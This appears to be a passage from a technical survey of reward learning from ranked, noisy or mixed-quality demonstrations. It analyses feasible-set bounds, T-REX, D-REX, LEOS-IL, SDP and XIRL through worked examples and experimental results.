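Even truly random pairs can be uninformative. In a grid world with lava, Larian and colleagues found that two random trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched the lava, so comparing them revealed little about the most important part of the reward. Emergency stops worked better there because they tended to come just before the agent entered the lava.

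Larian and colleagues proved that feedback from a single environment can leave the reward ambiguous, however much of it there is. If every route to the shelf crosses the same length of rug, comparing routes can't show whether the rug matters. They therefore select environments that expose different parts of the reward, then select feedback within them. They tested this on 50 grid worlds, holding out 10. Rewards learned this way led to optimal behaviour in the held-out worlds, while rewards learned from feedback spread evenly over the training worlds did not. The selection relies on a teacher who already knows the true reward, so the results show how informative feedback could be if someone could choose it perfectly.

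### Declared limits on each demonstrator's shortfall

Some demonstrators are hard to rank because each is good at a different part of the task. Kim and colleagues instead ask for a bound on each person's suboptimality, which is how far their behaviour falls short of the best possible return. A candidate reward is *feasible* if every demonstrator stays within their declared bound under it. The learner keeps all feasible rewards, which form the intersection of the sets that the individual demonstrators' bounds allow.

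A bound needs a fixed scale, since doubling every reward doubles every shortfall. Kim and colleagues therefore consider only non-negative rewards that sum to 1 over all state-action pairs. They describe behaviour by its *occupancy*, the discounted share of time spent on each pair. When the number of pairs is finite, the constraints are linear and a standard linear-programming solver can handle them.

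In the two-route example, let the better route have reward v and the worse one 1 − v, with v between 0 and 1. The true reward is v = 1, which keeps the gap of 1 between the routes. The demonstrator who takes the worse route 70% of the time then falls short by 0.7, so 0.7 is a correct bound, but it doesn't rule out any value of v. The demonstrator's shortfall is 0.7 × (2v − 1) when v is at least 0.5, which is never more than 0.7, and 0.3 × (1 − 2v) when v is below 0.5, which is never more than 0.3.

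Another demonstrator takes the better route 90% of the time, with a shortfall bound of 0.1. Every v above 0.5 still fits, because this person's shortfall is then at most 0.1. When v is below 0.5, the shortfall is 0.9 × (1 − 2v), which stays within the bound only if v is at least 0.444. The bound therefore excludes every reward that strongly favours the worse route, however many people habitually take it.

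The remaining rewards, from 0.444 to 0.5, favour the worse route only slightly, but an agent that optimises one of them takes that route every time. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) criticises most existing methods for choosing an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and optimising it as if it were the true one. It proposes instead choosing the behaviour whose worst loss over the whole set is smallest. Here that means copying the better demonstrator and taking the better route 90% of the time, which loses at most 0.1 under any remaining reward.

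### When more demonstrators help

Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the feasible set. Let α be the share of time the new demonstrator spends on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited, and let N be the number of pairs already visited. Kim and colleagues' Theorem 3.5 shows that the set must shrink if the new demonstrator's bound is below α/N. The proof constructs a reward of 1/N for every pair already visited and 0 elsewhere. All earlier demonstrators are optimal under this reward, but the new one falls short by α/N, so any bound below α/N excludes the reward from the set.

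The condition is demanding. A newcomer who spends 20% of the time on new pairs, after others have visited 50 pairs, needs a bound below 0.004. A bound of 0.1, which Kim and colleagues use in their experiments, can satisfy the condition only while fewer than ten pairs have been visited. But the condition is sufficient but not necessary for the set to shrink. The set shrinks exactly when some reward still in it would make the newcomer exceed their bound. The 90% demonstrator visits no new pairs but still shrinks the set, because their shortfall would be 0.9 if v were 0.

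Shrinking is useful only if the remaining rewards are close to right. Kim and colleagues measure this by the *gap*, the largest amount by which the truly optimal behaviour falls short under any feasible reward. Theorem 3.6 bounds the gap when some demonstrator, or some mixture of demonstrators, comes close to optimal behaviour:

gap ≤ distance from optimal occupancy + declared bound

The distance is the sum of the differences over all state-action pairs. For the 90% demonstrator it is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the theorem guarantees a gap of at most 0.3. The actual gap is 0.111, at v = 0.444. For the 70% demonstrator alone, the bound is 1.4 + 0.7 = 2.1, which is useless because no gap can exceed 1.

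Theorem 3.7 does not require a near-optimal demonstrator, because a poor one with an accurate bound can also rule out false rewards. For example, if three routes have true rewards of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a demonstrator who always takes the worst has a shortfall of 0.3, and may declare exactly that as their bound. A false reward of 0.4, 0.6 and 0 for the same routes makes the middle one look best, but it also puts this demonstrator 0.6 below the best, twice the declared bound, so it is infeasible. By the theorem, the gap is at most δ if, for every reward that makes optimal behaviour more than δ short, some demonstrator meets two conditions. Their bound must be within δ of their shortfall under some reward that makes optimal behaviour best, and optimal behaviour must beat them by more than that shortfall under the false reward.

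This requirement is stronger than it sounds. It fails if a false reward gives reward only for something optimal behaviour never does, because optimal behaviour then scores zero and outperforms no other behaviour. In the two-route example, v = 0 is such a reward, so the theorem can guarantee nothing better than the trivial gap of 1. More generally, δ must be at least the largest share of time that any policy could spend on a single action the optimal policy avoids. The theorem shows that near-optimal demonstrators are not always necessary, but it applies to few realistic tasks.

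### Why likelihood methods can stay wrong

In Proposition 3.9, Kim and colleagues compare feasible sets with the two usual ways of fitting a reward, maximum-entropy IRL and ranking with the Bradley–Terry model. They state that, for each method, there are data sets on which the bound in Theorem 3.6 is arbitrarily small but the fitted reward keeps a constant error.

For maximum entropy, the proof uses one choice between two actions. One demonstrator nearly always takes the right action, and many others always take the wrong one. Each demonstrator's β is a fixed function of their declared bound. Even a low β gives a bad demonstrator some weight, so enough of them reverse the fitted reward. For example, if the good demonstrator is right 90% of the time and has β = 5, nine bad demonstrators with β = 0.5 are enough. The bad demonstrators have no effect on the feasible set, because their declared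 bound of 1 excludes no reward function. The proposition does not cover methods that estimate β from the recordings, such as IRLEED, which could set β to almost zero for the bad demonstrators.

In the ranking example, only the best of three routes has any true reward. One demonstrator always takes the best route, two almost always take the middle one, and a fourth always takes the worst. The learner receives three correct comparisons, each ranking one of the other demonstrators above the fourth. Two of these comparisons are evidence for the middle route and one is evidence for the best route. The rewards must sum to 1, so giving more to one route leaves less for the others. The total Bradley–Terry penalty is about 1.3 if the middle route gets all the reward and 1.7 if the best route does, so the fitted reward favors the middle route.

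This example is consistent with the result that a complete ranking never leaves more ambiguity than an optimal demonstration. The ranking here is incomplete because nobody compared the best route with the middle one, and adding that comparison would put the best route ahead. The example also favours the feasible-set method, because the first demonstrator is optimal and the learner knows this from a declared bound of 0, so the best route must have the highest reward whatever the others do. The proposition shows that correct comparisons can still mislead when they cover the wrong pairs, which matters for any collection in which people label only some of the attempts.

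### Experiments with portals and arithmetic tools

To pick one reward from the feasible set, Kim and colleagues choose the one that maximises the average demonstrator's advantage over a baseline policy, which they assume is much worse than the demonstrators. They tested this in the portal world, using 100 recorded trajectories per demonstrator and 20 random maps. Besides the specialists who each know one portal, they tried a group in which the first demonstrator knows one portal, the second knows two and so on, until the twentieth is optimal. The table shows how far truly optimal behaviour falls short under the learned reward.

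| Demonstrators | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a different single portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The result for specialists is more interesting because no demonstrator there is close to optimal. Kim and colleagues present it as what Theorem 3.7 predicts, but the theorem concerns the worst reward in the feasible set, while the experiment measures one selected reward. The measure would also give a constant reward a perfect score of 0. Selecting for an advantage over the baseline discourages constant rewards, but the scores do not show how well an agent trained on the learned reward would perform.

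The language-model experiment with five arithmetic tools applied the same idea to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, using 2,000 training problems. Every dummy call had "unknown" in place of the tool's name. On 200 new problems, the feasible-set method ranked the correct answer above a copy with one wrong tool name 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. Its average was 70%, compared with 32% for maximum entropy.

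Much of this difference may come from the baseline. Only the feasible-set method received one, a set of answers in which every tool name was "unknown". Subtracting it cancels exactly the errors the demonstrators made, so the model learns mainly from the calls they got right. Real demonstrators do not mark their mistakes with the same word each time. Kim and colleagues did not report results for maximum entropy with the baseline, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the bounds from that of the baseline.

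The baseline can also undo the protection that the bounds provide. In the earlier example, one of five demonstrators takes the better route 90% of the time and the other four take it 30% of the time, for an average of 42%. Correct bounds require v to be at least 0.444. When no natural baseline is available, Kim and colleagues suggest a uniformly random policy, which takes the better route 50% of the time. Because the demonstrators take it less often than this baseline, the reward that most favours them over it is v = 0.444, and an agent that optimises this reward always takes the worse route. A baseline that always takes the worse route leads to v = 1, the true reward. Choosing a suitable baseline therefore still requires knowing what bad behaviour looks like.

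### Whether the bounds can be right

Every guarantee assumes that the declared bounds do not exclude the true reward. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be unknown and suggest tuning them, starting loose and tightening while monitoring validation performance and the penalties for violated constraints. Both experiments used 0.1 for every demonstrator, including the optimal one with all 20 portals, whose correct bound is 0. Neither experiment tested what happens when the bounds are wrong.

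A bound that is too loose wastes information. For example, a bound of 0.9 for the 90% demonstrator would exclude nothing. If the bound is too tight, it excludes the true reward. If the 70% demonstrator declares a bound of 0.1 instead of 0.7, only values of v between 0.333 and 0.571 remain, but the true value is 1.

The learner cannot detect this from the bounds alone, because a constant reward makes every demonstrator optimal and so satisfies every bound, however wrong. The feasible set is therefore never empty. Violated constraints could reveal a problem only if the learner also had to find a reward that clearly separates good from bad behaviour. Validation could also reveal one, but it requires an independent way to tell good attempts from bad, which is the information the learner lacked in the first place.

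Choosing a bound is hard even for someone who knows the demonstrators well. "Within 10% of the best" does not translate directly into a bound of 0.1, because the bound's scale depends on a reward that sums to 1 over all state-action pairs, and the portal world has 2,000 of them. Like IRLEED, the method cannot use unlabelled video.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) assumes one optimal expert in addition to the suboptimal ones with known bounds, as when a racing team has professionals and trainees. In the two-route example, the optimal expert's choice shows which route is better, so v must be at least 0.5. If a second person always takes the worse route and is known to be at most 0.3 worse than optimal, the gap between the routes is at most 0.3, so v is at most 0.65.

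Poiani and colleagues show that suboptimal experts help only where they do things the optimal expert does not, and that they help most when the bounds on their suboptimality are small. However, estimating the set of rewards with suboptimal experts included is at least as hard as with the optimal expert alone, and it can take many more recordings when the suboptimal experts choose some actions rarely. The paper's setting avoids the central difficulty of mixed-quality data because the learner knows which demonstrator is optimal.

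A ranking can partly substitute for an optimal expert. Kim and colleagues allow comparisons between demonstrators as extra constraints in the same framework. If a judge ranks the 90% demonstrator above the 70% one, by any positive margin, then v must be above 0.5.

| Information about the two routes | Possible values of v |
|---|---|
| 70% demonstrator, correct bound of 0.7 | 0 to 1 |
| 90% demonstrator, correct bound of 0.1 | 0.444 to 1 |
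| 70% demonstrator, mistaken bound of 0.1 | 0.333 to 0.571 |
| An optimal expert | 0.5 to 1 |
| The 90% demonstrator did better than the 70% one | above 0.5 |

The comparison is the only entry that excludes both the constant reward and every reward that favours the worse route. It does not determine the size of the gap in reward between the routes, but an agent choosing between two routes does not need that. The judge has to be right about which person did better but does not have to score either one.

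## Simulation experiments with ranked and low-quality demonstrations

A ranking of demonstrations is useful only if a learner can turn it into a reward function worth optimising. Researchers first tested this in simulators, using the same body for the demonstrator and the learner so that physical differences could not affect the results. Simulators also let experimenters hide the true reward during training and then use it to evaluate the trained agent.

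### T-REX: a reward from ranked attempts

Brown and colleagues introduced T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation) in 2019. It learns from recordings ranked from worst to best and does not need the demonstrator's actions. Each training example consists of two random clips, cut from two randomly chosen recordings. A neural network scores both clips, and training with the Bradley–Terry loss raises the total score of the clip from the better recording relative to the other. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, then trains a new agent to maximise the network's scores.

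Using clips makes up for a shortage of data. Twelve recordings give only 66 pairs, but a recording of 1,000 steps contains 951 different 50-step clips, so the same 66 pairs give about 60 million pairs of clips. Some labels are wrong, because a clip from the better recording is labelled as better even if it shows a stumble and the other clip shows the worse recording's best stretch.

A network trained on so few recordings can also learn accidental details. For the robot tasks, Brown and colleagues therefore trained five networks on different random pairs, scaled their outputs to the same spread and averaged them, which reduces the effect of any one network's errors.

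### Running robots

The first tests used three robots simulated in MuJoCo: HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner), Hopper (one leg) and Ant (four legs). Each has to move forward as fast as possible without falling. To generate demonstrations, Brown and colleagues trained a PPO agent on the ground-truth reward, saved a copy after every five updates and recorded 1,000 steps from each copy. They ranked the recordings by their true returns and gave T-REX only the worst ones. The reward networks learned from 5,000 pairs of 50-step clips.

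The table shows the distance travelled. The fourth column comes from a variant that ranks recordings by when the agent made them, on the assumption that a learner improves with practice.

| Robot and demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, ranked by time | Agent trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 | 199.1 |
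| HalfCheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, worst 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 15.9 |
| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 182.2 |
| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 182.2 |

With true rankings, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight rows. On Hopper, it nearly matched an agent trained on the true reward when it had the worst 9 or 18 demonstrations, but with the worst 12 it travelled only about 63% as far as that agent. T-REX did worst on Ant, where its learned reward matched the true one only loosely. With 40 demonstrations there, the agent travelled about an eighth as far as the best demonstration.

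Demonstration quality still limits what T-REX learns. In the nine worst HalfCheetah demonstrations, the robot crawls, and the agent trained on them learned to crawl faster. Only the best set of demonstrations led to something close to a proper running gait.

### Atari games and ranking errors

Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX on eight Atari games, using 12 recordings per game from partly trained agents. They hid the score and the number of lives on the screen so the network couldn't read them. They also required the clip from the better recording to start no earlier in the game than the clip from the worse one. This worked better than choosing clips without the restriction, probably because it encourages rewards that rise as a game progresses. It also gives the network a hint about how games work that a ranking alone does not contain.

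To test rankings supplied by people, they showed pairs of the same videos to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Six workers judged each pair, and the most common answer became the label. Excluding ties and pairs where "Not Sure" was the most common answer left 54 to 59 of the 66 pairs in each game.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, human ranking | Human labels that were correct |
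|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games with true rankings and in five with human rankings. These scores are the best of three training runs, so a typical run would probably score lower.

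Some of the high scores are also weak evidence that the learned reward was right. In Q*bert, the agent found a repeatable trick for luring an enemy off the edge of the board that no demonstration contained, and the learned reward predicted true scores poorly. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner, so the agent lost narrowly instead of winning.

The share of correct labels does not explain the human results well either. T-REX did fine on Beam Rider with 63% of labels correct but failed on Pong with 80%. In a more controlled test on Hopper, Brown and colleagues swapped neighbouring demonstrations in the true ranking and found that T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of the pairs. These swaps mostly misorder demonstrations of similar quality, whereas a careless human judge can also get an easy pair wrong.

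A further experiment used demonstrations from novice human players, ranked by game score, instead of trained agents. T-REX outscored the best player in three of five games, including Video Pinball (20,000 points to 4,210). It scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge and less than half the best player's score in Ms Pacman.

### D-REX: noise as a source of rankings

Someone still has to rank the recordings for T-REX. D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), which Brown and colleagues published later in 2019, makes its own ranking in four steps:

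1. Train a policy by behavioural cloning on the unranked demonstrations, which must include actions.
2. Run the cloned policy many times, replacing some of its actions with random ones. At a noise level of 0.25, each action has a 25% chance of being random.
3. Treat every run with less noise as better than every run with more, and runs with equal noise as equally good.
4. Give these ranked runs to T-REX, then train an agent on the resulting reward.

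The method assumes that the cloned policy does better than random behaviour and gets worse as noise increases. It therefore treats behaviour that becomes rarer with noise, such as moving forward, as desirable and behaviour that becomes more common, such as falling over, as bad.

On the two MuJoCo robots, D-REX used a single 1,000-step demonstration and generated 100 runs at 20 noise levels. The agent's return was 973 on HalfCheetah, compared with 188 for the demonstration, and 2,072 on Hopper, compared with 1,168 for the best demonstration. GAIL, which trains a policy until a classifier cannot tell its behaviour from the demonstrations, did better on Hopper, with a return of 2,700.

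For Atari, D-REX used ten demonstrations per game and 100 runs at five noise levels. Brown and colleagues compared it with an agent that received a reward of 1 for every step it stayed in the game. The comparison matters because both T-REX and D-REX squash the learned reward to a positive number on Atari, so an agent always gets some reward for surviving. The scores are again the best of three runs.

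| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | Reward of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in six of the seven games, but a reward for surviving, which uses no demonstrations, did so in three of those six. Enduro and Seaquest are better evidence for D-REX because a player can survive indefinitely in those games without scoring. The survival reward may also explain why T-REX did well on Beam Rider despite so many wrong labels, since T-REX scored below the survival reward's 5,584 with either ranking.

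### When more noise does not mean worse behaviour

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) object in *Imitating the Imperfect* that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex tasks. They did not test this, and their experiments do not include D-REX. Brown and colleagues found that, on average, scores fell almost steadily as noise increased on Hopper, HalfCheetah and seven Atari games, which supports the assumption that noise lowers performance. Brown and colleagues' supporting argument is weaker because it is based on the number of mistakes, and more mistakes need not mean a lower return.

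The D-REX experiments provide some evidence for the objection. In most Atari games, a clone with no noise often got stuck. In Breakout, for example, it might never launch a new ball after losing one. A little noise helped, so Brown and colleagues set the lowest noise level at 0.02 instead of zero. On the MuJoCo robots, they discarded pairs of runs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, which made training more stable.

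Brown and colleagues also added four recordings per game in which the player did nothing and ranked them last by hand. Without these, the trained agent sometimes sat at the start screen collecting small rewards. They acknowledge that this builds in some knowledge of the task.

A more serious problem arises when the demonstrators share a bad habit. In the example with two routes to a shelf, a clone of the demonstrators takes the worse route 70% of the time. This falls to 60% when half of its choices are random and to 50% when all of them are. D-REX ranks the least noisy runs highest, although they contain the most trips by the worse route. This example violates the assumption that the demonstrators do better than chance, but a milder habit can mislead D-REX even when that assumption holds. If a demonstrator always circles the target zone before delivering a block, noise makes both the circling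 and the delivery rarer, so the learned reward can favour both.

### Using the differences between demonstrators

Pan and colleagues propose LEOS-IL, which uses the existing variation between demonstrators instead of creating variation with noise. It assumes that every demonstrator mixes state-action pairs from one optimal policy and one suboptimal policy, in unknown proportions.

LEOS-IL first trains a classifier to guess which demonstrator made each move. Suppose Ann makes optimal moves 90% of the time and Ben 10%, and both contribute the same number of moves. A move that only the optimal policy makes has a 90% chance of being Ann's, and one that only the suboptimal policy makes has a 10% chance. If the proportions are known, LEOS-IL can convert the classifier's guesses into the probability that a move is optimal. It starts from random proportions and alternates between estimating these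 probabilities and updating the proportions. If the estimated proportions end up nearly equal for all demonstrators, it starts again.

The classifier separates moves into two groups but does not identify which group is the good one. Swapping the labels fits the data equally well, the same reversal that Armstrong and Mindermann found in inverse reinforcement learning. Pan and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by asking an expert to check five moves, though one was enough in a separate test. The agent then trains on a reward that rises with the estimated probability that a move is optimal. LEOS-IL keeps updating these estimates with the agent's own behaviour as it learns. T-REX and D-REX fix the reward before training starts, so it can be wrong in situations that the demonstrations did not cover.

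Pan and colleagues tested LEOS-IL on four MuJoCo robots, using six simulated demonstrators whose share of optimal moves ranged from 10% to 90%. LEOS-IL earned at least twice the reward of the next best method that had no access to the quality labels. On Ant it earned 6,085, against 1,744 for the next best and 6,766 for the optimal policy that supplied the good moves. When the demonstrators made only 5% to 15% optimal moves, it still earned 5,932 on Ant. On HalfCheetah it earned 8,751 and 7,335 in the two settings, far below the optimal policy's 15,948. LEOS-IL never beat the optimal policy, so it is better at finding good behaviour in a mixture than at improving on it.

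The test setup also favoured LEOS-IL somewhat. Pan and colleagues built the data by mixing moves from two saved policies, as the method assumes. They also set the share of moves that LEOS-IL treats as optimal during training to the true average. On Ant with the weaker demonstrators, the correct share was 10%. Setting it to 20% cut the return from 5,932 to 1,757, while setting it to 5% made little difference. Someone with real demonstrations would not know the right share, and a low guess would be safer. LEOS-IL also requires labels for who made each recording and what actions they took, so it cannot learn from unlabelled video.

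### Poor data as a head start for preference learning

Other researchers use bad data to reduce the number of preference labels they need. *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2025) introduces Sub-optimal Data Pre-training (SDP), which takes behaviour that is almost certainly bad, such as 50,000 steps of random movement, and labels every step with the lowest possible reward. A reward network trains on these labels before anyone gives feedback. The agent also starts with this data in its memory and practises briefly, so that the first clips a person compares show new behaviour. Ordinary preference learning follows.

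The labels are slightly wrong because even random movement sometimes earns a little reward. Muslimani and Taylor argue that the error is small and the extra data makes up for it. As the reward network improves, the agent replaces the old labels in its memory with the network's current estimates. Performance suffered when they left the labels at the minimum throughout training.

The experiments tested SDP with four preference-learning algorithms on nine simulated tasks, from walking to hammering. A simulated teacher compared clips using the true reward. The versions with and without SDP received the same number of preference labels and the same low-quality data. SDP significantly improved final performance or learning speed in 23 of the 36 combinations and did not significantly worsen either in the other 13. With PEBBLE, one of the four algorithms, and 48 labels, SDP raised the return on a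 pole swing-up and balancing task from 226 to 534. On the hammering task, with 7,500 labels, success rose from 10% to 66%.

Muslimani and Taylor compared algorithms at equal label budgets and did not measure how many more labels the others would need to match SDP. The nearest evidence of label savings comes from a variant in which the teacher gives single clips numerical ratings. With as few as 60 ratings, agents using SDP finished about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

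SDP also beat PEBBLE on final performance or learning speed in each of two balancing tasks when people provided the labels. Sixteen participants compared clips for one or both tasks, giving 40 or 48 labels per task.

SDP depends on the data being low-quality. It failed when Muslimani and Taylor gave the minimum reward to recordings of a fully trained agent. Applied to a whole mixed-quality collection, it would train the network to give successful attempts the minimum reward too. Someone would first have to separate out the poor attempts, though this may be easier than ranking every attempt.

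*Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) proposes another way to work with few preference labels, which is to fit one reward to demonstrations and preferences together. The method looks for a reward that explains the preferences and whose best policy would also make the demonstrations likely. However, it treats the demonstrations as expert behaviour, so a mixed-quality collection would bias the reward towards whatever the demonstrators did most often.

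### Quality along one axis

In most of these experiments, good and bad attempts differed in only one way: how long an agent had trained, how much noise it received, or how many of its moves came from the better of two policies. Real attempts can be good in one respect and bad in another.

Suppose three recordings of a running robot score 1, 2 and 3 for speed and the same for staying upright. A reward for speed alone and a reward for staying upright alone both rank them correctly, but the first trains a runner and the second may train a robot that stands still. Only a recording in which the two qualities differ, such as a fast run with bad posture, could show which matters. Checkpoints of a single learning agent seldom contain such a recording because the agent tends to improve at everything together. T-REX did badly on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman, which Brown and colleagues note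 require players to navigate mazes while balancing several objectives.

Most of the rankings also came from the true reward, which always weighs speed against posture in the same way. People may weigh them differently from one another, or from one day to the next, in which case no single reward can fit all of their labels. Experiments with simulated teachers cannot reveal this problem, and they are common. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half had tested their methods on people other than the authors.

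## Simulation experiments with rewards learned by aligning videos

Unlike T-REX and D-REX, XIRL (Cross-embodiment Inverse Reinforcement Learning), a method by Zakka and colleagues, learns from videos of several different bodies doing the same task, without any ranking of the attempts. It also needs no recorded actions or labels for which body appears in which video. It can work without this information because it assumes that every video ends in success.

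### Matching moments across videos

XIRL builds on a method for aligning videos. *Temporal Cycle-Consistency Learning* (Dwibedi, Aytar and colleagues, 2019) developed this method for recordings of people. In its example of pouring a drink, the container and speed vary, but in every video a hand touches the container and then lifts it. To match these moments across videos, a network has to represent progress through the task and ignore most other details.

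Marking the matching frames by hand would be slow, so the method uses a check that needs no labels. An encoder φ turns each frame into a short vector, its embedding. For each frame t of video A, the method finds the frame of video B with the closest embedding, then the frame of A whose embedding is closest to that one. If this is frame t, the frame is *cycle-consistent*. Training adjusts the encoder to make as many frames as possible cycle-consistent.

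A small change to the encoder usually doesn't change which frame is closest, but gradient-based training needs a quantity that changes smoothly. Temporal cycle-consistency (TCC) therefore replaces each choice of a single closest frame with a weighted average. Below, aₖ and bₖ denote the embeddings of frame k in videos A and B.

1. Compute the *soft nearest neighbour* of aₜ in video B, an average of B's embeddings that favours the close ones:

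   v = Σₖ αₖ bₖ, where αₖ = exp(−‖aₜ − bₖ‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖aₜ − bⱼ‖²)

2. Cycle back by weighting A's frames according to their closeness to v, and take the average frame number:

   μ = Σₖ βₖ k, where βₖ = exp(−‖v − aₖ‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖v − aⱼ‖²)

3. Penalise the distance from the starting frame with the loss (μ − t)².

Suppose each frame's embedding is a single number. Video A has three frames, at 0 (the start), 2 (halfway) and 4 (the finish). Video B shows a slower agent and has four frames, at 0, 0.5, 2 and 4. Starting from A's second frame, 88% of the weight falls on B's third frame, and the soft nearest neighbour is 1.86. Cycling back to A gives an average frame index of μ = 1.98, close to the original index of 2, so the loss is only 0.0004 and the videos align despite their different lengths.

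An encoder that gave every frame the same embedding would do badly, because every search would end in the middle of the video. The first and last frames of A would each have a loss of 1, but the middle frame would have a loss of 0 because the average happens to fall there. Dwibedi and colleagues reduce this problem with a loss that also penalises spreading the weight over many frames. Zakka and colleagues omit this penalty.

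### From alignment to a reward

XIRL trains the encoder on pairs of videos drawn from all the bodies together and then freezes it. To define the goal, it averages the embeddings of the N videos' final frames:

g = (1/N) Σᵢ φ(final frame of video i)

The reward for a state s is the negative squared distance to that goal, divided by a constant:

r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ

Here φ(s) is the embedding of an image of the state. Zakka and colleagues set κ to the average distance between the videos' first frames and the goal, which keeps the rewards in a range that suits reinforcement learning. κ doesn't affect how the rewards rank states.

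Some earlier methods scored a learner at each step against the same step of a reference video. This fails when one body takes twice as long as another to do the task. A reward based on distance to the goal does not depend on timing, so a slow gripper and a fast stick can use the same one.

The learned reward is also dense, since it changes whenever the embedding moves closer to or further from the goal. The ground-truth reward does not increase when an agent approaches a block.

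### The X-MAGICAL benchmark

Zakka and colleagues built the block-pushing world described earlier as a test for this setting and called it X-MAGICAL. Its four bodies solve the task differently. The long stick can sweep all three blocks into the zone at once, while the short stick and the gripper often have to move them one at a time. The reward network takes an overhead image of the scene as input, but the learning agent receives exact positions as numbers, which makes learning easier than it would be for a robot with only a camera.

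To make the demonstrations, they trained one agent per body on the ground-truth reward with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm. They then recorded the agents, discarding failures, until they had 1,000 successful videos per body. The table also shows how much practice each body received in the later tests of learned rewards.

| Body | Average demonstration, in steps | Practice steps in the tests |
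|---|---|---|
| Long stick | 48 | 75,000 |
| Medium stick | 60 | 225,000 |
| Short stick | 82 | 500,000 |
| Gripper | 111 | 500,000 |

The videos therefore vary widely in speed and route but not in outcome. Zakka and colleagues say that their approach scales to experts "with varying skill levels", but in simulation they test this only for differences in speed and strategy.

### Results on successful videos

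In the easier test, the learner's own body appeared in the videos. In the harder one, the encoder trained on three bodies and the agent had the fourth. Zakka and colleagues repeated each experiment five times and compared XIRL with four other rewards:

- distance to the goal in the features of a network trained only to classify photographs
- the output of a classifier trained to recognise the final frames of demonstrations
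- distance to the goal in an embedding that matches bodies by elapsed time, as if they all worked at the same pace
- distance to the goal in a time-contrastive embedding, which pulls neighbouring frames of a video together and pushes distant ones apart

XIRL's agents needed less practice than agents trained on any of these, including when the body was new. SimCLR, a general method for learning image features without labels, was also tested with the long and medium sticks. It did poorly when trained on the block-pushing videos. A version trained on photographs did much better with the long stick, which makes the task easiest, but poorly with the medium one.

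In both tests, agents also learned at least as fast from XIRL's reward as from the true reward (the fraction of blocks in the zone), and some learned faster. This is probably because XIRL rewards approaching a block as well as delivering it. Such a reward can speed up learning even if it is no more accurate about what counts as success.

Another experiment used videos of people pushing a puck to train a robot arm. Zakka and colleagues ran it only in simulation and did not train a policy on a physical robot. They compared XIRL with the task's sparse reward and with Reinforcement Learning from Videos, an earlier method that needs people to pair up matching human and robot frames. XIRL needed no such pairs, and the arm learned with less practice than it did with either alternative.

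XIRL can recognise some failures even when trained only on successes. In a set of 93 real videos, a person used bare hands, gloves, tongs and other tools to move five pens into one cup and then into another. After training on successful runs, the reward for an attempt that left the pens in the first cup reached about half that of a completed one. In a simulated drawer-opening task, an arm that collided with the drawer still earned some reward for moving towards it. These are single illustrative runs, but they suggest that failures do little harm when they appear after training. Failures in the training videos are harder to handle.

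### Aligning a failed video with a successful one

Zakka and colleagues argue that their videos must have some moments in common because they all show the same task. But videos of failed attempts also show that task, and they lack its later moments.

Video A from before has frames embedded at 0, 2 and 4. A failed video, in which the agent gets halfway and stops, has frames at 0, 2 and 2. The soft nearest neighbour of A's final frame in the failed video is 2. Cycling back from there leads to A's second frame instead of its third, for a loss of 1. The encoder can cut this loss to 0.0004 by moving the failed video's last frame from 2 to 4, which gives the failed ending the same embedding as a successful one.

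A failed ending with one block in the zone can look much like the middle of a successful run, and the encoder can embed one at 4 and the other at 2 only if the images differ visibly. They could differ in the agent's position, for example if the agent tends to stop in a corner, but the encoder would then represent a feature unrelated to the task.

The pressure also depends on how many videos show failed attempts. The loss averages over pairs, so a few failures among a thousand successes have little effect. In the collection that Mattson and colleagues used, only a quarter of the videos show successes, so about 15 in 16 random pairs include at least one incomplete attempt for the encoder to align.

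### Averaging successful and failed endings

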